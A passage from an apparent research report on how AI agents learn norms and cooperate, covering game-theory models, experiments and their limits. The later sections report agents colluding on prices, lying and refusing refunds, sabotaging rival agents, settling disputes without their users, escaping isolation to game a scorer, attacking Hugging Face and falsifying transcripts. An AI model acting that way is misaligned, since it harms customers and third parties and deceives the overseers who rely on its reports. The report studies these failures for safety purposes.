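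Suppose five agents share a lake that can supply 50 tons of fish a month, as in GovSim, and each takes 10 tons. The group then decides that each month one agent will take 30 tons and the other four will take 5 tons each, with a different agent getting the large catch every month. The total is still 50 tons. An agent that has only learned to take 10 tons now breaks the rule every month, usually by taking twice its share.

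### A shared idea of what to punish

In 2012 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast published an account of norms that does not depend on any special feature of human psychology. In their model, a group shares a classification that labels each action as punishable or not. Ordinary members do the punishing, for example by criticising offenders or refusing to deal with them. If members can count on offences being punished, self-interest is enough to make them comply.

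The hard part is getting everyone to punish the same things. In the four-player public goods game, fines of 5 tokens from each of the other three were enough to deter a free-rider who saves 12. If one of the three thinks that keeping the tokens is acceptable, the fines come to 10 and the free-rider ends up 2 tokens ahead. Small groups can settle such disagreements by talking, but larger ones often rely on a chief, a council of elders or a court. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) treat such an authority as a solution to equilibrium selection, because it picks out one of the many patterns of punishment that could be stable.

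The account is less definite about how groups overcome second-order free-riding. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that members punish partly to show that they still support the shared order, which would collapse if nobody did.

Normative competence is the ability to find out which norms hold in a setting, predict how others will judge conduct, and act accordingly. Researchers who build on this account argue that AI agents will need it because nobody can write instructions for every situation. Suppose a retailer tells an agent to choose suppliers by price, quality and reliability, and a local politician then asks the agent to drop a supplier who opposed her re-election. The instructions don't cover this request, and the right response depends on the law and on what the community thinks of companies that give in to such requests.

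An agent that can predict punishment can also predict when it will escape punishment. The researchers therefore distinguish competence from compliance, which means following the norms even when breaking them would have no consequences. They propose to measure competence by how much an agent loses compared with one that knew the norms from the start. Some loss may be unavoidable, because even a perfect learner will sometimes be punished if it can discover a rule only by breaking it. They would measure compliance by how many more punishable acts an agent commits than a group member who follows the rules.

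They also want agents to help enforce norms, for instance by refusing to buy from a firm that ignores court orders. Otherwise, firms would have less reason to obey the courts as agents replaced human buyers. Agents would need institutions they can consult quickly, such as a service that refers hard cases to a jury of people or predicts what the jury would decide. Much of this is still a proposal, but Sarkar and colleagues have tested one part.

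### Finding out whose rules count

Sarkar and colleagues placed a GPT-4 agent in a simulated farming village where one or more chiefs announced which fruit everyone should pick. Before the agent acted, an add-on called a normative module used the language model to predict whether the villagers would criticise a choice and whether each chief would. The module then gave more weight to chiefs whose views matched the villagers' criticism.

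The other villagers followed fixed scripts. In the first experiment, they ignored the only chief, picked a different fruit and criticised anyone who obeyed. Among five of these villagers, the agent with the module almost completely stopped picking the chief's fruit, while an ordinary GPT-4 agent still picked a lot of it. The second experiment had several chiefs, and the villagers all obeyed the same one. The agent with the module picked that chief's fruit at least 90 percent of the time in every version, but the ordinary agent often failed to settle on it.

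This comes closer to human norm-following than a fixed rule does, because the agent learns whom the group treats as an authority. If the chief it has learned to follow asks for pears instead of apples, the agent can switch the same day. The agent would be slower to notice that the villagers had turned to a different chief. In a common version of the module's learning method, each wrong prediction halves a chief's weight. If the old chief has always been right and the new one has been wrong three times, the old chief has to be wrong four times before the agent prefers the new one. If the new chief has been wrong 20 times, the old one has to be wrong 21 times. The experiments did not test this, since the villagers never changed their allegiance.

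Sarkar and colleagues also did not test whether the agent would follow a norm when it would do better by breaking it. The instructions stated that the village did better if everyone picked the same fruit, and no agent gained by picking another. The researchers ran each trial only three times and acknowledge that they did not examine the incentives to comply or to punish.

### What would someone like me do here?

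An agent with the module chooses partly by predicting criticism. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people usually decide more directly. In this theory, a person in effect asks what someone like them does in a situation like this, then does whatever best completes the pattern, much as a language model continues a text. For example, a diner in a quiet restaurant lowers her voice without estimating how likely a complaint is.

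Leibo and colleagues' theory is meant to explain why appropriate behaviour depends on context, is often arbitrary, usually takes no deliberation and changes over time. They define norms by the approval and disapproval that strangers in a community conventionally express. People can't state some of these norms precisely. For instance, they agree when someone stands too close in conversation but couldn't write down the correct distance. A developer therefore can't put every norm in a prompt, though a model trained on enormous amounts of human writing may have learned many of them.

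Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with an older AI safety problem, how to make a cleaning robot throw away sweet wrappers but not stray phones. Researchers once expected to have to build such distinctions into the robot's goal. A language model has already learned that a phone probably belongs to somebody, and a user can simply tell it to act as a human cleaner would.

The theory fits the finding that people cooperate more when a game is called the "Community Game", because the name may change the kind of situation they think they are in. But it has trouble explaining why the name had no significant effect when players already knew their partner's move, although they were still in a "community".

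The approach should work best where agents can draw on plenty of precedent. There is little precedent for how a purchasing agent with 10,000 copies should behave, so it might imitate the wrong human role. In the fishing group, an agent might take an equal share because equal shares are common in its training data, unless something reminded it of the new rule. Copying established behaviour can also preserve bad norms, as Leibo and colleagues recognise.

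### Practice with harmless rules

Communities often enforce rules with no obvious use, such as rules about what to wear or eat. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that these "silly rules" can help a group keep its important ones, because members can tell from them whether others still enforce the group's rules.

Suppose a newcomer thinks a village is equally likely to enforce its rules or to neglect them. Villages that enforce their rules punish 80 percent of breaches, and the others punish 20 percent. After seeing one breach punished, the newcomer should be 80 percent sure that this village enforces its rules, and after seeing three punished, 98 percent sure. If the only rule is against poisoning the well, it could take decades to see three breaches, and those breaches could kill many people. A few silly rules, such as rules about hats, would provide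 the same evidence within days. They would also give early warning if villagers stopped enforcing rules in general. The advantage disappears if the silly rules take too much effort to follow or enforce.

Raphael Köster and colleagues tested a related idea in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). Their agents began with no knowledge of norms and learned by trial and error while foraging for berries. One kind was poisonous, but the harm came later, so agents struggled to connect it with the berry. In some groups the poisonous berry was taboo, and the simulation marked agents that had eaten it so that other agents could punish them. These groups learned to avoid the poison better than groups without a taboo.

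Other groups had a second taboo, on a harmless berry. The agents lost food under this rule, but they did better overall because it gave them more practice at punishing. They first learned to enforce the rules, and this led them to comply.

Agents in the experiment learn to comply because others punish them, which is an important part of how humans follow norms. But the designers chose the taboos, had the simulation mark each offender, and removed the problem of second-order free-riding by rewarding agents for punishing correctly. If the taboo moved to a different berry, agents could keep punishing whoever was marked but would have to relearn which berry to avoid.

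### Agents that care about the total

Developers could instead give agents prosocial goals that make them value what others receive. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents will need such goals because contracts and other rules cannot cover everything that matters.

Two companies might have their agents write software together. A contract can require each agent to deliver its half, but neither company can verify how carefully the other's agent tested the code. If the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma used throughout this report, with careful testing as cooperation and careless testing as defection, selfish agents will test carelessly because the contract pays the same either way.

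Huang and colleagues prove that in such conditions no available mechanism lets selfish agents do as well, on average, as the best outcome for the group. This follows almost immediately from their assumption that, whatever mechanism the designer chooses, some situations will arise in which no best outcome is an equilibrium for selfish agents. The assumption fails if a contract can cover everything relevant, as in the theorem behind CoopEval, so the result's practical importance depends on how often contracts leave something relevant out.

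In their model, a prosocial agent values

own payoff + λ × total payoff of all the players.

In the running game, cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 2 + 4λ and defecting is worth 3 + 3λ. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3λ and defecting is worth 1 + 2λ. Cooperating is better in both cases when λ is above 1. If all the agents care enough about the total, the best outcome for the group becomes an equilibrium, and in a dilemma like this one each also earns more than selfish agents would.

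Huang and colleagues tested five models on high-stakes prisoner's dilemmas in which each agent also chose a level of effort that no contract could detect. The table shows how often, on average, the models reached the best joint outcome:

| | Told to maximise own payoff | No such instruction | Told to maximise the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Agreement without enforcement | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
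| Contract enforced by software | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

As predicted, enforced contracts did not solve the problem for selfish agents. These agents usually cooperated on the actions the contract covered, but often saved effort on those it could not cover. The right-hand column is weaker evidence because those agents were instructed to maximise the total, so their cooperation mainly shows that they followed the instruction.

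The middle column may be more useful to developers. Models without either instruction did almost as well as prosocial ones once they had discussed and approved an agreement, even though nobody enforced it. People in Ostrom's common-pool experiments also mostly kept such agreements.

Prosocial instructions also helped in a version of the GovSim lake. Entirely prosocial groups kept the fishery going about four months longer than entirely selfish groups and caught more fish. Enforced contracts did not increase the catch, because agents set limits well below what the lake could sustain and seldom revised them.

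Huang and colleagues estimated each model's λ from choices it made without a contract or special instructions. The estimate was about zero for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B, far below the 1 needed in the running dilemma. It was about 4 for GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, though that model's choices were also the most random.

Training could make a prosocial goal more durable than a prompt would. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi used moral rewards to fine-tune a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, and another was the pair's combined payoff. This training could undo a selfish strategy the model had learned earlier, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other games.

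The first reward teaches something like a norm of reciprocity, but it can't help the model detect that a group follows a different norm. In the fishing group, an agent that aims for the largest sustainable catch still has to find out whether the others are using equal or rotating shares, because both add up to 50 tons.

Selfish agents can also exploit prosocial ones. Unless something prevents this, users who copy the most successful agents will gradually abandon those that always cooperate, as happened in the CoopEval simulation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that even one defector can make a group collapse. They suggest agents could check one another's code for a prosocial goal before cooperating.

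Such a check would not have to be perfect. Suppose that half of all agents are selfish, and that prosocial agents always pass the check and cooperate only with partners who pass it. Prosocial agents then earn more on average than selfish agents as long as fewer than one in three selfish agents pass. But an agent that cares only about the pair's total payoff would cooperate even with a known defector, because the pair earns 3 if the agent cooperates and 2 if it defects. The agent itself would get nothing. To protect itself, it also needs a rule such as "cooperate with those who cooperate".

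### Playing against a copy

Two AI agents may be copies of the same program, which gives them another possible reason to cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents will do.

Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the running dilemma, because a player who considers switching takes the other player's strategy as fixed and would gain by defecting. In what Meulemans and colleagues call an embedded equilibrium, a player who considers switching may also change its prediction of what the other will do. An agent facing an exact copy of itself expects the copy to make the same choice. It therefore compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium.

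Cooperating can be the better choice even if the agent isn't certain that its partner is a copy. Suppose the partner is a copy with probability *s*, and otherwise cooperates with probability *q* whatever the agent does. On average, cooperating earns 2*s* + 2(1 − *s*)*q* and defecting earns 1 + 2(1 − *s*)*q*. The terms containing *q* cancel, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 1/2.

Agents can also discover that they are alike. Meulemans and colleagues describe two identical agents that play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Suppose each starts 25 percent sure that the other is a copy. Each thinks an unrelated agent would defect in the first round with probability 1/2, and in both of the first two rounds with probability 1/4. Both defect in the first round, and because their moves match, their confidence rises to 40 percent. After they both defect again, it rises to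 57 percent, and they cooperate from the third round on. If their initial confidence is too low, they defect forever.

Many decision theorists reject this reasoning. They argue that defecting still earns 1 more whatever the copy does, because an agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice. Defenders reply that copies who accept this argument get 1 each, when they could get 2 each by treating their own choices as evidence of what the other will do. A developer who decides how every copy will behave can avoid part of the dispute, because the developer does cause both choices and can make both copies better off by having them cooperate with each other.

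Agents might not need to read each other's code to recognise a similar partner. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues let agents see only a single number measuring their similarity, and proved that this signal can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to each other's code.

An agent that misjudges the similarity can lose badly. If it believes that *s* is 0.8 when the true value is 0.2, it will cooperate with many partners who defect. Running on the same model is weak evidence that two agents will make the same choice, because the setting strongly affects what they choose. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, cooperated far more often in high-stakes stories than in games with neutral labels. Two copies working for different users could therefore behave quite differently.

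Successful cooperation can hide agents' mistaken beliefs about each other. Meulemans and colleagues define a weaker, "subjective" equilibrium in which each agent's beliefs only have to fit what it observes. Two agents may wrongly believe that they would always make the same choice. As long as both cooperate, neither finds out what would happen if one defected.

Copies that cooperate for this reason are not following a norm, since neither expects approval or punishment. Their reasoning resembles universalisation, but it rests on a prediction about the partner instead of a judgment about what everyone ought to do. It also works poorly for the rotating catch, where members have to take different amounts. Copies could do this only by sharing a rule such as "take 30 tons when it is your turn", which they would first have to learn.

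### Training against varied partners

Agents can also learn to cooperate without starting from any belief about similarity. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. The partner was another learning agent in half the games and, in the rest, a simple program that cooperated with a fixed probability for each outcome of the previous round. The agents were selfish and were not told which kind of partner they had.

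The agents came to cooperate with each other under two different training methods. They ended up defecting when they trained only against another learner, or knew from the start whom they were facing. Knowing less about a partner helps because an agent then has to work out how the partner plays and adapt during the game, and the partner can take advantage of this.

Weis and colleagues examined this process in stages, first training an agent against the simple programs until it could adapt to each one. They then trained a new agent against that agent, and the new one learned extortion, which means making cooperation worthwhile for the other player while keeping a larger share of the gains. When two extortionate agents met, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthened the effect.

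Weis and colleagues think similar training could work for language models, because these models also learn from varied examples and adapt to what they see. The agents in their study were much smaller and played only one two-player game. They learned to deal with a particular partner, and no third party judged their conduct. They might adjust to a partner who followed a new rule, but they could also adjust to one who exploited them.

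### The same reasons in a different order

To enforce norms together, agents need to judge the same conduct in the same way. The psychologist Sydney Levine and the cultural evolution researcher Michael Muthukrishna are leading a project on how AI agents can cooperate without harming others. They plan to measure how reliably agents reason about rules and agreements, and to test in lifelike simulations which mechanisms from human societies help agents cooperate. They will also judge the norms agents settle on against explicit standards of fairness.

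The Centre for Human Progress, which runs the project, cites 2026 research by Tennant and others in which four leading models changed their moral judgments in up to 22 percent of cases when the same considerations came in a different order. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) point out that most reasoning tests focus on factual subjects, although people also ask models questions that have no agreed answer.

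Such inconsistency could weaken a norm. Suppose five copies of a model judge the same cases, and each copy is randomly given the considerations in one of two orders. If the order changes the verdict in 22 percent of cases, the copies would disagree in about 21 percent of cases. An agent thinking of breaking a rule could not be sure how many copies would punish it.

People may be no more consistent than language models. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites research in which order and wording affected human judgments, but describes it as unsettled whether these effects are larger in language models. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) reports a test with 25 scenarios on matters such as cutting in line, in which people gave similar judgments whether they answered questions about the consequences before or after judging the act. However, changing when those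 questions are asked is different from reordering the considerations themselves.

The models' judgments seem to waver mainly in hard cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that superficial edits to a dilemma had little effect on whom models blamed. Changing the point of view had more effect, as did asking for a verdict before an explanation instead of after it, mostly in borderline cases. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) is more favourable, finding that models can identify and weigh moral considerations at least as well as human experts. The two findings are compatible, because a model could reason well about most cases and still waver on close ones, which are also the cases that human groups take to a court or a chief.

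A model may also judge an action wrong and then choose it. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) found this gap in some models. Asking them to think about what was at stake brought their choices closer to their judgments, and helped more than a non-moral task of the same length. In one open model, OLMo-3, just naming the norm produced about a third of the improvement. Naming a norm helps only if somebody knows which one applies. An agent that joined the fishing group after the change would still have to find out that equal shares were no longer the rule.

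## Large and mixed populations, and cooperation that harms outsiders

Thousands of AI agents, built by different companies and working for people who never meet, may come to share the same websites and markets. They will know little about one another, and many will deal with people as well as other agents. Cooperation in such populations can break down even when many agents are willing to cooperate, and when it holds, it may harm outsiders.

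### Hundreds of agents, and users who copy success

Asking a language model for every move takes a lot of computation in a large group. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this by having models write their strategies in advance. A model described a strategy in words, then turned it into a short program that could play on its own. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half asked for one that served the agent itself. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 programs in all.

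The programs played three games for 20 rounds each, in groups of up to 256, and saw only how many members had cooperated in earlier rounds. In the public goods game, each contribution doubles. In a threshold game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes 1. In a resource game, players harvest gently or intensively, and the resource never grows back if they all harvest intensively in the same round.

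No model did best in every game. In the public goods game, groups of Gemini agents did well even when every member had selfish instructions, because Gemini's selfish programs cooperated fairly often until the last round. Groups made up mostly of GPT's selfish programs came close to the worst possible result. But in the resource game with 64 players, Gemini groups got only halfway from the worst total to the best even when every member had group-minded instructions, while Claude and GPT groups did well. A developer who tested only one game or only small groups could easily pick the wrong model.

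Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could change their model and their instructions. In each generation, every agent played at least four games. Each user then compared earnings with one other user and might copy that user's model and instructions. Higher earnings only mildly raised the chance of being copied, from 50 percent when the two users had earned the same to 73 percent when the other user had earned as much more as the games allowed. The table shows the population after about 2,000 generations. A score of 0 percent is the lowest total the game allows, and 100 percent is the highest.

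| Game | Group-minded agents, groups of 4 | Score, groups of 4 | Group-minded agents, groups of 64 | Score, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish instructions came to dominate all the large groups. The 23 percent score in the threshold game is slightly below the 24 percent that a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed.

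Group size matters partly because it changes the payoffs. A player who contributes 1 to the public good gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Chance also helps small groups. If half of all agents are group-minded, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such agents, and its members will earn a lot and attract imitators. This will almost never happen in a group of 64.

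The agents in this simulation had no reputations or contracts and could not talk. In CoopEval, where agents had such mechanisms, copying whatever succeeded made cooperation more common. The two results are compatible because competition between users favours whatever the rules reward. Willis and colleagues also point out that real users may stick with a brand or care about more than earnings, so the simulation shows the direction of competitive pressure but is not a forecast of real behaviour.

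### Adding agents that always cooperate

One easy remedy would be to place a few reliable cooperators in each group. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tested this in 108 sessions of a public goods game with ten agents. None, one or two of the ten were simple programs that contributed everything they had in every round. The others ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Each token in the pot returned 0.3 tokens to every member, and agents carried their earnings from round to round. Hu and colleagues also varied whether agents saw individual contributions or only the average, and whether they knew when the game would end.

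Without the fixed cooperators, agents began by contributing about 55 percent of their wealth, and the share fell by roughly 3 percentage points per round. One fixed cooperator almost stopped the decline, and with two, contributions rose slowly. Showing individual contributions helped about as much as adding one fixed cooperator.

After ten rounds, each agent learned that it would play once more, with nine strangers, keeping only a summary of what it had come to believe. How much it gave this time depended heavily on the model, but not significantly on how many fixed cooperators it had played with. Gemini agents gave generously, DeepSeek agents gave about 4 of their 10 tokens, and most GPT-4.1 agents gave very little. The exceptions were those that had played with two fixed cooperators while everyone's contributions were visible, which gave about 2 tokens more than would otherwise be expected.

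Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with a norm without adopting it, but the test doesn't establish this. A human conditional cooperator who joins a group of strangers also has reason to start again cautiously, and on Bicchieri's account people follow a norm only while they expect others to. The experiment had no human participants for comparison. In practice, someone running a platform has to keep the fixed cooperators in place and make sure their losses are covered, since they lose 0.7 tokens on every token they give.

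### People with one AI in the group

In mixed groups, people might cooperate less once they know that one member is a machine. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested this online with 236 people. Groups of three people and one simple program played a public goods game for ten rounds. In each round, every player had 100 tokens, and each token put in the pot returned 0.375 tokens to every member. Some people read that the fourth player was human, and others read that it was an AI. The program always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average.

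The label made almost no difference. Contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40 in both conditions, with an estimated gap of about 1 token between the conditions. People gave more after rounds in which the others had given more, and this effect was equally strong under both labels. People in both conditions also rated the same contributions as acceptable and cooperated about equally often in a prisoner's dilemma afterwards.

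Mutzner and colleagues conclude that behaviour drives cooperation and identity does not. The claim about behaviour is weaker than it sounds, because participants saw only the group's total and couldn't tell what the fourth player had done. Those grouped with a program that gave everything contributed about as much as those grouped with one that gave nothing. The experiment therefore shows that a label on one member in four matters little when nobody can see that member's choices. It is weaker evidence about how people respond to an AI that visibly free-rides.

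The estimate is also less precise than it appears. Mutzner and colleagues calculate that a difference of more than about 4 tokens is unlikely, but their model treats participants as independent even though people in the same group influenced one another. There were only about 80 groups, or 13 for each combination of label and program. Nearly a fifth of the participants also doubted what they had read about their group, though leaving them out did not change the result.

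People may react differently when they are in the minority. Mutzner and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Makovi and others in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. Letting participants punish one another raised cooperation, but the gap closed only when they could also reward one another.

### Fair agents that clash

Even if every agent in a mixed population wants to be fair, the agents may have learned different ideas of what fairness requires. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, illustrate this with a game that has the following payoffs. Suppose that two companies' agents have to settle on a common data format:

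| | Column picks format A | Column picks format B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks format A** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks format B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

An agent that aims for the largest total picks A, for a total of 5. An agent that puts the worse-off player first picks B. An agent that maximizes the product of the two players' average payoffs, a standard Nash proposed for bargaining, would use a single coin toss to choose A or B for both players, giving averages of 3 and 1.5. All three principles are impartial and reasonable, but if Row's developer chose the first and Column's chose the second, Row picks A, Column picks B, and both get 0.

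This mismatch differs from free-riding because neither agent gains from it. Punishment designed for free-riders can make matters worse. Stastny and colleagues also trained agents on a more complex game in which players collect coins on a grid. Some agents treated a partner's different idea of fairness as defection and retaliated.

Agents trained separately cooperated well when they met in a prisoner's dilemma, where it is obvious what cooperating means. In games like the one above, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same principle as each other, and much worse if they followed different ones.

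As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues give an agent a list of acceptable principles. If its partner seems to be following another principle, the agent tries a different one from its list, and it punishes only what it recognises as real defection. In the simple game, coordination then failed only when the two agents' lists had nothing in common. However, a stubborn partner can exploit this flexibility. If Row's agent accepts either format and Column's agent accepts only B, they will always use B, and Row gets 2 when it might have had 4. Each company therefore has a reason to make its agent stubborn, but two stubborn agents can end up with nothing.

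*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* describes the same problem from the developers' side. Suppose two developers each train a population of agents until its members treat one another fairly and none could do better by changing its strategy alone. Both populations pass all their developers' tests, but they may have settled on different equilibria, in which case each does badly when it meets the other.

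Beliefs can clash in the same way. Suppose one agent threatens another, which can give in and lose 2 or refuse and risk losing 10. The target should give in only if it thinks the threat is more than 20 percent likely to be genuine. If the target's estimate is 10 percent but the threatener believes it is 50 percent, the threatener will commit to the threat, the target will refuse, and both will suffer the worst outcome. This could not happen if they used the same estimate. Developers could avoid such failures by building one agent together or by choosing agents that match. If that is too demanding, they could at least agree on how their agents will bargain and form beliefs when the stakes are highest.

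### Sellers that cooperate against buyers

When agents do share an equilibrium, it may be one that the rest of society would rather they had missed. Sellers face a social dilemma among themselves. Suppose *n* sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. If all charge the same high price, they share a total profit of *P* per round. A seller who undercuts the others slightly takes nearly all of *P* once, after which a price war leaves nobody any profit. With a probability δ of another round, keeping the price high is at least as good when

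(*P*/*n*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *P*, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

That is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. Agents that can change prices many times a day will nearly always expect another round, so the condition is easy to meet.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which between three and eight agents bought at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Conversation and visible behaviour helped these sellers overcharge, just as they had helped Ostrom's players protect a common pool.

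Giving the agents prosocial goals would not necessarily prevent collusion, because the result depends on whose payoffs they count. Suppose the product costs 10 to supply, 100 people would buy it at 11, and each price increase of 1 loses 10 buyers. At 11, the sellers earn 100 in total. At 15, they sell 60 units and earn 300. The 60 remaining buyers pay 240 more, and the other 40 lose purchases that were worth about 80 more to them than the old price, so buyers lose about 320 in total. An agent that cares only about the sellers' total will collude to gain the extra 200, but it won't if it also counts the buyers' losses. Universalisation has the same ambiguity, since the answer to "what if every seller did this?" depends on whether the agent considers buyers too.

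Training can accidentally make collusion more likely. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic had trained it to do business tasks and to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Claude Opus 4.8.

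### Agents that put one another first

An agent's own user can become an outsider, just as customers are outsiders to a cartel of sellers. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model, initially unaware of one another, had to convert the same program into three different languages. Most copies soon assumed that someone was obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival work. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs per model ended by force or not at all. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce.

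A truce is clearly better than sabotage, and in many cases the agents explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. But in several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict themselves by holding a contest for the fastest program. The agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but still favour Rust. The losing agents then abandoned their users' requests. Somebody had to be disappointed, since only one language could win, but the problem is that the agents decided who without asking the people concerned.

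A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on separate hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. They worked together on ways to trick the program they thought would score them. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn more about the scoring.

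Some agents risked their own tasks for this project. For example, agents volunteered to shut down the software they were supposed to break into, to find out whether the system would replace it with an easier version. If it didn't, the volunteer would almost certainly fail. The whole group would learn from the result no matter who ran the experiment, so a selfish agent should have left it to another agent. Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents did not free-ride and often pressed one another into such sacrifices.

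The sacrifices were probably smaller than they look, because it takes little altruism to give up a chance of success that one thinks is close to zero. Recruiters sought out agents that had little time left. Some targets also believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen the answer in a forbidden way, and one recruiter used this argument.

Nobody has established why the agents agreed. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. The agents may have picked up patterns of solidarity from human writing, trained in groups that earned rewards together, or given in to pressure because developers train models to be agreeable. Anderson adds that OpenAI suspects a related kind of training, in which agents learn to take assignments from a coordinating agent. These explanations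 could all be partly right, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

Agents on the message board cooperated fairly well, though they sometimes quarrelled. They divided up the work, developed conventions such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to protect shared tools, and warned newcomers not to look at the forbidden answers. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report the group or stop it. More than 90 percent of the agents already using the board when the attack began soon joined in. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help their peers and thought the research would be useful. The Turkana warriors also cooperate to take what belongs to others, and in both cases the norms that produce loyalty inside the group don't protect its victims.

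### Conditions that agents lack

Human communities that manage a commons well tend to have stable membership, and their members can see what the others do and would lose a lot by leaving. Groups of AI agents may have almost none of these features. Operators can copy or rename agents, which weakens reputations and penalties. Copying also distorts voting, because if each agent in a group has one vote on the rules, a company can win by running more agents.

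An agent also usually has no lasting stake of its own, unlike a Shasta rancher. Many agents stop when their task ends, so a penalty that comes afterward can't deter them. The recruiters on the message board exploited this by approaching agents with little time left. Anthropic notes that agents currently enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

Human enforcement is also slow compared with AI agents. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could handle a limited number of jobs. They wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. Valencia's water court met once a week. One such program could make 18 million requests between sittings, and the water would be gone before anyone complained.

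Finally, copies tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. When 30 agents on the same model started work on a game together, 18 gave their first code branch the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once. Suppose 100 agents share a resource that fails if ten of them overuse it in the same hour, and each has a 1 percent chance of misjudging the limit in a given hour. The chance that the resource fails in that hour is less than one in a million if their errors are independent, but one in a hundred if they all err together. In both cases, an average of one agent in a hundred makes a mistake.

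Shared errors weaken enforcement too, because a monitor built on the same model as the agents may overlook the same things. Anderson recommends running monitors on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family. Agents with different makers and tasks should also vary more than the identical copies in Anthropic's experiments.

### What agents could do more easily

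Agents do have an advantage over people, because their behavior can be recorded more completely. Mathew and Boyd relied on what the Turkana remembered and chose to tell them about their raids. METR's investigators could read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. With records this complete, a group could enforce rules that human communities can't, such as limits on private agreements between sellers.

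Somebody still has to read the records, and a record is good evidence only if the agents it describes cannot change it. The investigators had so much material that they left most of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts.

Agents could also make promises that others can check, because an agent's decision procedure can be shown to others and a person's can't. The programs in Willis and colleagues' experiment were short enough for a developer to read, test against every possible sequence of moves in a small game, and reject if they behaved badly. Two companies could let each other inspect such programs before their agents met, but each would need proof that the other was running the program it had shown. A fixed program may also behave badly in a situation its author never considered.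 Sellers could use such programs to maintain a cartel. If each published a program that responds to any price cut with a price war, none would gain by cutting prices.
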